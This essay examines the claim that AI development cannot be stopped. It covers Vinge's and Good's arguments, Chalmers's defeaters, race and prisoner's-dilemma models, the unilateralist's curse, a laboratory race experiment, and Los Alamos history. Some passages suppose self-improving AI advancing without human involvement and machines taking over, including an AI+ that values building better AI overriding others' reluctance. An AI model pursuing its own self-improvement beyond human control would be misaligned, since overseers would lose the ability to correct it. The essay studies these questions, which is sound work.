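# The argument that AI development cannot be stopped because anyone able to build smarter systems will build them

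## What does the argument claim, and who first made it?

The inevitability argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that nobody can stop people from building machines smarter than humans, because anyone able to build one has strong reasons to, and anyone who refrains only lets someone else build it first. People who make this argument often add that once AI is good enough to design better AI, each advance will lead to further advances without human work. The version that writers still quote comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction.

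Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, the point after which the old ways of predicting human affairs stop working because something cleverer than people is driving progress. He allowed that it might be impossible, but wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that work toward it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that forbidding such advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

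If one country bans a kind of machine, the machine is still as useful as before, so a rival without the ban builds it. The first country loses the advantage and prevents nothing, and a government that can see this coming has little reason to pass the law. But Vinge states his conclusion for a harder case, in which all the governments are frightened together. He doesn't say who the "someone else" would be then, though it could be a cheating government or a laboratory that no government controls. His conclusion depends heavily on the extra assumption that even universal fear would fail to produce a ban that everyone keeps. Even the economist Noah Smith, who restated the argument in 2026 in his newsletter Noahpinion, thinks that sufficiently scared people could arrange a slowdown, though not a complete halt.

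### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The older claim, about self-improving machines, goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

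Vinge quotes this passage, including its final condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many others leave that condition out, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in a book excerpt, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

Good does not mention rivals in that passage. He wanted the machine, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building it early. He brought up rivalry in a biographical note he wrote in 1998, a copy of which his former assistant gave to Barrat. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. "He thinks we are lemmings," he wrote of himself, in the third person. By then Vinge had already linked competition to the self-improving machine,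 so Vinge is the better candidate for originator of the whole argument, with Good as the originator of its second half.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help more. It is "full" when no human takes part. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Recursive self-improvement can also happen without an explosion. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a 10 percent gain in intelligence that yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the systems would never be more than about 21 percent better than the one that started the process.

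For the opposite case he quotes a 1996 calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. Computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and the AIs doing the work run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, so that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years if physics did not interfere. (Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the estimate.)

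Compute is the computing power used to train AI models, run them and experiment on them. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its time. A capability race is a contest in which several groups each try to build more capable AI sooner than the others.

### The six premises

Neither author numbered his premises. The combined argument needs about six:

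1. Systems smarter than the present ones, and eventually smarter than people, are possible.
2. Each advance toward them benefits whoever builds it.
3. Several groups are able to build them.
4. No restraint binds all of those groups.
5. Better AI speeds up AI research.
6. People therefore lose their part in that research.

Vinge's sentence applies only if smarter systems are possible, and he described what would happen if they were not. Some participants at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If so, the computers of the day might have fallen short of the brain's computing power by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge thought, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further progress, and nothing would ever "wake up". Chalmers, by contrast, argues that people should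 be able to produce human intelligence, and faster than evolution did, because evolution had no foresight and people have some.

For the second premise, Vinge needs to show only that an advance benefits its builder. This can be true even if the advance ends up leaving everyone worse off.

Premises 3 and 4 need to be read together because the number of groups able to build smarter systems determines how many groups a restraint must cover. If frontier training takes so much compute that only a handful of developers can pay for it, a rule has to bind only those developers. If a clever group with ordinary computers could build such systems, the rule would have to cover nearly everyone, and Vinge's pessimism would look much better founded.

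The first four premises together support the claim that the race continues, and the last two support the claim that it continues without us. Either claim can be false while the other is true. If AI never speeds up its own research by much, rival developers, each afraid to stop, could still continue for decades with humans doing the research. If AI could take over its own research, but the few groups able to get it that far agree not to and keep their agreement, a runaway would be possible but nobody would start it.

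The "therefore" in premise 6 is also open to doubt, because research could in principle get faster without excluding people, with a laboratory's staff still choosing what to work on. Premise 5 has critics in the explosive form that Good gave it. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), calls the growth assumptions behind it scientifically implausible and thinks that Chalmers's defence does not rescue them.

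### Rivalry, curiosity and expected benefit

Vinge attributes continued AI development mostly to rivalry, in which an advance is worth having because a competitor would otherwise have it. Researchers may also continue because they are curious whether the technology works, and people may want its benefits even without a competitor. The motive matters because a treaty that every rival trusted would remove the fear of losing the race, but not the curiosity or the desire for the benefits.

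The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris presented the argument from benefit to a large audience in his TEDSummit talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016). He asks listeners to picture two doors. Behind one, progress in building intelligent machines stops. Because intelligence is so valuable, the only things Harris can imagine stopping that progress are catastrophes such as a full-scale nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact. Behind the other door, machines improve year after year until they are smarter than people and begin to improve themselves.

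Harris says that anyone who doubts this outcome must reject one of three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that human intelligence is probably nowhere near the peak of what is possible. The second assumption is the one that bears on inevitability. Harris supports it by pointing out that people badly want cures for Alzheimer's disease and cancer, an understanding of economic systems, and better climate science. "So we will do this, if we can," he concludes, and "there's no brake to pull". He thinks the speed of progress doesn't matter, because any progress will eventually lead to the same outcome.

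This is a decent argument that progress will not stop forever, but a weaker one for anything more practical. The first door requires a permanent stop, lasting "generation after generation", so a fifty-year pause would still count as going through the second. The argument is therefore very little help in judging whether governments could hold off superhuman AI for twenty years. Its list of possible causes of a stop also omits an obvious one, that people might look at the technology and decide against it.

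Besides the benefits of AI, Harris points to competition. He says companies and governments will probably see themselves as racing, and that to win this race is to win the world. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so he calculates that a six-month lead is worth 500,000 years of thinking. That figure assumes that a mind can turn all of its extra speed into results, without ever waiting for an experiment to finish. Even so, the two halves of the argument can reinforce each other, because if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead is worth more and the reason to race grows. Harris ends by recommending something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race, so he seems to think the race is avoidable even though he regards the machine as inevitable.

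### Chalmers's "absent defeaters"

Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form. He uses "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for systems as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. His time limits are loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, and he qualifies every step with "absent defeaters".

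A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. The term rests on the idea that someone who is able to do a thing, wants to do it enough, and finds the circumstances reasonably favourable will do it. Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, such as a global war or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, where people could build the next system but don't care to, and active prevention by legal, financial or military means. Chalmers classes prevention as motivational, though the people being stopped might see it as a circumstance. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to stop an intelligence explosion, but finds it far from obvious that there will be any.

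A blogger at Rationally Speaking (2009) who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk was unimpressed, and took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way. On that reading, the argument is only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which is true of nearly everything. Chalmers rules this reading out in the published paper, where only a failure to use an existing capacity counts as a defeater. If people turned out not to be clever enough to build AI+, or if the gains dwindled after a few generations, the argument would be wrong.

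So the argument has content, but its conclusion is weaker than inevitability. The philosopher Jesse Prinz made this point in a 2013 reply, calling AI++ likely but "not quite inevitable", depending on how likely the defeaters are. Vinge in effect puts the chance of a successful motivational defeater at zero. Chalmers leaves it open, and says only that prevention might not succeed indefinitely.

He encountered Vinge's reasoning when he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. Somebody asked whether the US government might try to prevent the creation of AI or AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only raise the chances of a foreign power creating them first. One discussion at a military academy is weak evidence of what a government would do, but it suggests that the argument can persuade the sort of people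 who would be in the race.

Chalmers also considers the reply that progress is still inevitable because a single AI+ that greatly values creating better AI would be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance. He agrees if that system comes first, but if other AI+ systems already exist, they may be able to control it and stop it from creating better AI. Similarly, a human group that refuses to stop is a serious problem if it is in the lead, but less so if stronger groups can stop it.

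Vinge called the Singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible, but he thought people could still influence how it unfolds. "And yet ... we are the initiators," he wrote. He argued that people are free to set the initial conditions so that events go less badly, although it may not be clear which small changes would help. His position therefore falls a little short of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a course that human choices barely alter. In his account, the Singularity comes about through human choices, which he thought he could predict.

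The freedom he describes is hard to reconcile with the rest of his paper, though. A few paragraphs earlier, he argues that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous models without such rules. If competition makes both bans and safety rules fail, it is hard to see which initial conditions people would still be free to set. Vinge suggested putting more work into "intelligence amplification", which means using computers, networks and better interfaces to make people more capable. He had hoped to find that this was clearly safer, but he wrote that about all he was sure of was that it might give people more options.

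## Why would a developer go ahead while fearing the result?

Vinge expected work on superhuman machines to continue even if every government was in deadly fear of them. Those governments would presumably all be glad to see the work stop. The usual explanation of how they could fail to stop it is the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle from game theory in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess they serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

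Two AI developers, A and B, could be in the same position. Each can either rush or hold back by testing its systems thoroughly and delaying the ones that worry it. Each cell of the table shows the value of the outcome to A, then to B. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by holding back. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by holding back. So A rushes, B does the same for the same reason, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3. Neither has to be wrong about the danger, since the payoff of 1 already accounts for the chance that a rushed system does harm. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at the AI company OpenAI, call this sort of situation a collective action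 problem, in which everyone would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect.

The dilemma depends on how afraid the developers are. Suppose A believes that a rushed system would probably ruin A too, even if B holds back. A's payoff for rushing while B holds back then drops from 4 to below 3, so A will hold back as long as it expects B to do the same. A strong enough shared fear therefore removes the dilemma, which fits Noah Smith's view that sufficiently scared people could arrange a slowdown. The table best describes developers who worry about their own system but worry more about losing to a rival's, and the real payoffs may differ from it in other ways too.

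### Racing to the precipice

The table shows care as all or nothing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let it vary in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Each team in their model has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

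In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. They leave out values of e above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

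The easiest case to follow has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by D and chooses safety s. To overtake, the rival has to set its own safety just below s − D, so its chance of success and its expected reward are both about s − D. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which gives the rival an expected reward of s(1 − e). The rival does better by overtaking when s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1, without giving the rival a reason to overtake.

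With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and goes ahead with an 80 percent chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.4, it chooses 0.5. The rival then expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from staying behind and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from overtaking, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the rival would expect 0.36 from staying behind and nearly 0.4 from overtaking, so it would cut its precautions to get in front.

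This is a more detailed version of the prisoner's dilemma. At enmity 0.4, a leader using total safety would get 1 and its rival 0.6, but in the race each gets half as much, 0.5 and 0.3. At enmity 1, the rival gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to agree to a truce unless the leader offers it a share of the winnings or they make the agreement before either knows who will be ahead.

Governments may feel more of this enmity than companies do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the prospect of one country dominating the world through superintelligence could set off a security dilemma between the United States and China, in which each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other. They quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which corresponds to an enmity close to 1 in the model. But they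 also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. A government that took this view would go ahead without fearing the result.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, every team knows all teams' capabilities. Capabilities are random and spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When µ is close to 0, in the only equilibrium, no team takes any precautions.

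With no information, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. Against this, it makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), so the teams take less care as their number or their enmity grows. With private information, a team of capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), which means that weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful. (In both formulas safety stops at 1.)

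The chances of disaster in this table come from putting a few values into their formulas.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Every case in the table is worse with five teams than with two. Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams always makes disaster more likely when teams have no information or public information, but not always when information is private. If skill matters a great deal, only unusually weak teams take risks under private information, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, for example, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

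Their more surprising result is that ignorance is safest. The abstract states this too broadly, implying that every increase in knowledge brings more danger. In the last two rows of the table, public information does better than private, and they acknowledge in the text that this can happen when enmity and µ are both low. The model also gives information no way to build trust, and they note that secrecy could make agreements harder to reach, so the result is not a case against inspections or openness between developers. In 2013 they thought AI researchers were effectively in the no-information condition, since nobody knew how hard AI was. Developers who publish test scores with each new model are probably closer to the public-information condition.

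The model's main limitation as support for the inevitability argument is that it assumes somebody always builds the AI. Teams can choose how carefully to race, but they cannot call the race off. The model can therefore explain why frightened developers cut corners, but it can't show that they are unable to stop. Armstrong and colleagues themselves look for ways to make the race safer, such as merging teams, building trust between countries, and steering research towards approaches where risk-taking gains little.

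### The unilateralist's curse

A project can go ahead against the wishes of nearly everyone involved even without rivalry. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several agents who all want only the common good, any one of whom could take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on its own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best for the group.

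If ten groups can each start a dangerous project, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore about 65 percent. With only two groups, it would be 19 percent. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

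The 65 percent figure is probably too high for AI developers because their judgements are not independent. They read the same research and hire from the same pool, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes matched perfectly, the figure would drop back to 10 percent.

Groups could also learn from each other's caution. Suppose a group starts out thinking the project has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and that every group judges correctly 90 percent of the time. If the group judges the project safe, its confidence rises to 90 percent. Learning that another group assessed the project and declined brings it back to 50, and a second refusal brings it down to 10. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a forum post, examines agents who update on others' behaviour in this way, and its author broadly agrees that this is a version of the conformity that Bostrom and colleagues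 recommend. However, the group has to know that the others held back because they thought the project dangerous, and not because they lacked the money or were still working on it in secret.

Another forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects to the recommendation itself and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not clearly support it. That seems a fair objection to conformity as a general rule, since many useful things began with one person ignoring everyone else. It has less force when a step cannot be undone.

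In this case the group that goes ahead is the one that isn't afraid, and the other nine hold back without preventing the result. A treaty that ended all rivalry between the ten would not solve the problem unless it also stopped each of them from acting on its own judgement.

### An AI race in the laboratory

All of this is theory about agents who calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a race with real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round had a 20 percent chance of being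 the last, giving an expected length of nine rounds.

The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split it. Each round also paid both players 1 unit if they both chose Safe and 2 units if they both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 units and the Safe player got 0.6. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk was highest for a winner who had chosen Unsafe every time, at 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

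The prisoner's dilemma comes from the setbacks and not from the single round, in which two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. If both always choose Unsafe, they can expect about 61 each when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 when it is 60 percent and 7 when it is 90 percent. Rushing together therefore leaves them slightly better off at the lowest maximum risk and much worse off at the other two. But even when the maximum is 90 percent, a player who chooses Unsafe once against an always-Safe rival takes the whole prize at a 10 percent risk, and can expect about 99 units.

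From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions beforehand, that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how often that person chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent version after the first results had not matched their original model.

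The finding in the title comes from a search through the data afterwards. Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, which Fernández Domingos and Han attribute to fear of falling behind. The statistical support is weak. When both players had just chosen Safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among participants who had themselves just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest instead that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

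There is better evidence that people copied their rivals. In the simpler analyses, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Even this effect was smaller, and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), in the analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start.

Copying can also keep people safe. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of a population whose members learn from whoever earns more. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, the most successful strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Two players who both do this never choose Unsafe. At 60 percent, the most successful strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy, and at 10 percent it was to choose Unsafe every time. These results assume that people learn from higher earners fairly consistently,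 but the version of the model that best fitted the real participants had much more randomness.

A game like this can show whether ordinary people respond to a rival as the theories assume, under rules that are the same for everyone, and to some extent the participants did. But they all had a rival, so without a comparison group playing alone, we can't tell how much competition contributed to Unsafe play. Drawing conclusions about companies is even harder. A company has lawyers, investors, regulators and a reputation to consider, and its decisions take months and involve many people, while the participants had two minutes per choice and a few pounds at stake. They also couldn't talk to each other, make a deal or leave the race without losing their pay. Most importantly, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas people fear that advanced AI will cause a disaster for everyone,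 including the developer that held back. The game didn't test whether that kind of shared risk would make players more careful or less.

Another way to learn about real companies is to ask people who know the industry, although this only produces opinions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts gave anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. They rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 to 5. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that pushes developers or states to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49, level with the highest scores for any risk. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from this source by 2030 at 16.6 percent (confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) if companies and governments carried on as they were. This figure is hard to interpret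 because a catastrophe here means something like a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, and the second is far less terrible than the first.

Saeri and colleagues interpret their results along the lines of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer that slows down bears the whole loss while society at large gets the benefit. But the experts' estimate fell to 7 percent if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to deal with the risks, one of the largest drops for any of the 24. So the experts don't seem to think the race is beyond anyone's control, though Vinge doubted that the racers would make those efforts.

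### When cooperation pays

Askell and colleagues ask what would have to be true for a developer to hold back willingly. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B holding back. A should hold back if its expected value from doing so, averaged over what B might do, is higher than its expected value from rushing. They identify five conditions that make this more likely:

- High trust: A is more confident that B will hold back.
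- Shared upside: both holding back is worth more.
- Low exposure: A loses less if it holds back and B rushes.
- Low advantage: A gains less by rushing while B holds back.
- Shared downside: both rushing is worse.

With the payoffs in the table at the start of this section, trusting B gives A no reason to hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to A and rushing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, so rushing is better by exactly 1 whatever the value of p. Trust can matter if the payoffs change. Suppose fines or lawsuits reduce the payoff from rushing alone from 4 to 2. Rushing is then worth p + 1, and A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to hold back too. If a developer that held back alone also received 0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because some customers prefer a careful supplier, the threshold would drop to one third.

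The last condition, making the shared disaster worse, can get one developer to hold back while leaving the other free to exploit its caution. If both rushing were worth −1 and the other numbers in the original table stayed the same, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to rush. Askell and colleagues note that in games of this kind, more trust weakens the incentive to cooperate.

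Askell and colleagues think that ordinary institutions already change companies' incentives in other industries. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, but Askell and colleagues think they don't race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive. Industries can also police themselves, with mixed results. The American nuclear power industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's safety programme, possibly because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. According to Askell and colleagues, AI developers face weaker pressure of this sort because buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

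Cooperation here means only that a developer keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety. It can still compete as hard as ever on everything else. Even full cooperation would therefore leave developers racing to build more capable systems, though with better precautions.

Developers are more likely to cooperate when they expect to meet the same rivals again, because they can build trust early and they risk retaliation if they cheat. Askell and colleagues therefore think that one-off games like the one in the table make the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are. This advantage shrinks if AI progress becomes very fast, because one round could decide everything and leave no later round in which to punish cheating. Close competition also makes cooperation harder, because a developer whose rival is just behind has more to gain by breaking an agreement and more reason to expect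 the rival to break it first.

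## Would curiosity keep the research going without a rival?

If scientists build what they can because the problem attracts them, ending the rivalry between AI developers might not end the work.

People who believe curiosity would keep the research going without a rival usually quote J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In testimony that the quotation collection WIST (2025) dates to 13 April 1954, he told a government board that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He said that people argue about what to do with it only once it works, and that this was how it had gone with the atomic bomb.

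In 1949 Oppenheimer and other government advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. By his account, they disliked the weapon but did not think it impossible. Two years later physicists had a far better design. Oppenheimer later told the board deciding whether he should keep his security clearance that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", according to the transcript in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002).

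Oppenheimer had a rival and an employer to think about as well as an appealing technical problem, although his account sounds as though a clever design overcame a moral objection. The Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, and President Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in early 1950. Oppenheimer also testified that he would have done anything he was asked to do if he had thought it technically feasible, which is closer to duty than to curiosity. And because he was under suspicion for opposing the hydrogen bomb, he had an obvious reason to present his change of mind as a technical matter.

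Geoffrey Hinton's version is harder to explain away. Hinton, a computer scientist, did much to develop deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind modern AI. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet", as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported. He didn't mention a rival or a duty. He thought intelligence agencies were already trying to abuse similar technology, but he expected AI itself "no sooner than 2070", so the worst of the harm must have seemed a long way off.

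His career is better evidence than his remark. Deep learning worked poorly for decades because computers were too slow, but a few researchers kept working on it. According to The New Yorker, large datasets and cheap video-game processors made it work from about 2010, without any profound theoretical breakthrough. So researchers can keep an unfashionable idea going for decades with little prospect of winning anything, although in this case they also had to wait for the games industry to make the hardware cheap.

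Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, and the company continued its AI work without him. He has since become a public authority on the dangers of AI, as The New Yorker's *Are We Doomed* (2024) describes. When someone asked him how well safeguards on AI would work, he replied, "My advice is to be seventy-six." Fear can evidently change the mind of a very curious man, though Hinton was 75 when he resigned and had made his main discoveries long before.

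### Los Alamos after the German threat

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the atomic bomb, comes close to a natural experiment because events removed one reason for the work, the fear of a German bomb, and left others in place.

Fear of a German bomb had brought in people who would not have worked on such a weapon out of curiosity alone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, thought of the bomb in February 1939. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he tried to put it out of his mind because he felt scientists shouldn't work on weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German scientists might lack his scruples, and he started work when war broke out. Richard Feynman recalled in *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* that joining the bomb project meant interrupting the research he most wanted to do. He joined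 because he knew of no reason the Germans couldn't build a bomb if the Americans could.

The threat of a German bomb faded gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not accept this as final. In November 1944 the Alsos Mission, an Allied team that followed the armies into Europe to look for German atomic work, reached Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, who later wrote that it found "irrefutable documentary evidence" there that Germany had no atomic weapons. Groves stayed unconvinced until the following spring. Work on the bomb continued, and Los Alamos tested the first one in July 1945, eight months after the Strasbourg find and two months after Germany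 surrendered.

Rotblat did leave. In November 1944 his superior, James Chadwick, told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat immediately asked to go home. The Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* gives this account and calls him the only wartime Los Alamos scientist to leave for moral reasons. A few others had refused to take part from the start, including the physicists Max Born and Lise Meitner, according to Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*.

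Rotblat's departure was probably less simple than the story now told about it. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's own account, though no less noble. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers in his archive contradict parts of that account. *The Non-Neutral Scientist of Neutrons*, in the Polish magazine Przekrój, adds that he was lonely in America and didn't know what was happening to his family in Poland. If those worries were a large part of why he left, even the one clear case of a scientist leaving because the rival had gone is mixed evidence.

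### Why the others stayed

*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay Rotblat wrote some forty years later, gives the reasons he had heard from colleagues for staying on the project. The most frequent was scientific curiosity. These colleagues wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed the project should have stopped, but were afraid that leaving would damage their careers.

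This is the best testimony for the power of curiosity, but it has limits. Rotblat gives no numbers, and he was recalling conversations from decades earlier. More importantly, he was describing only the scientists with a social conscience, whom he considered a minority. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Times Higher Education's *Pure science, no apologies* puts the physicist Robert Serber among those who believed in research for its own sake and left the consequences to other people. Germany's defeat gave scientists like him no reason to leave, so their staying needs no special explanation.

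Feynman said he had joined the bomb project because of Germany, and when Germany lost, it never occurred to him to reconsider. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he said, and he called this immoral. Hans Bethe, another leading physicist at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that the scientists began thinking about the moral implications only when the bomb dropped on Japan. Feynman was as curious as anyone, and he said the real prize in science was "the pleasure of finding the thing out." But he continued because he was working hard on a project that was going well, not because he had weighed that pleasure against the danger.

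It is nearly impossible to tell which scientists stayed on the bomb project out of curiosity and which stayed to help win the war, because both motives ran out at almost the same time. The test on 16 July 1945 showed that the bomb worked, and some of Rotblat's colleagues had talked of perhaps leaving at that point. The bombing of Hiroshima followed only three weeks later, and the war with Japan ended that August.

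Weapons research continued after the war, but by then the Soviet Union was the rival. Rotblat thought that scientists became "almost addicted" to making weapons and helped keep the arms race moving. Ted Taylor, who designed bombs at Los Alamos, described testing devices that nobody intended for the stockpile, only to learn where the limits lay. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, he agreed that the work had been, in a way, self-generating, although weapon requests did come from Washington later on. Curiosity led to extra designs and tests that rivalry alone would not explain, though the government was still paying for them.

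The scientists at Los Alamos could not have kept the project going by themselves in 1945. Groves had no intention of closing it, and Rotblat says that nobody would have expected him to. Rotblat also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. If Groves believed this, he still had a rival after Germany's defeat, even though the rival that had persuaded many of the scientists to join was gone.

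### If one scientist abstains, someone else makes the discovery

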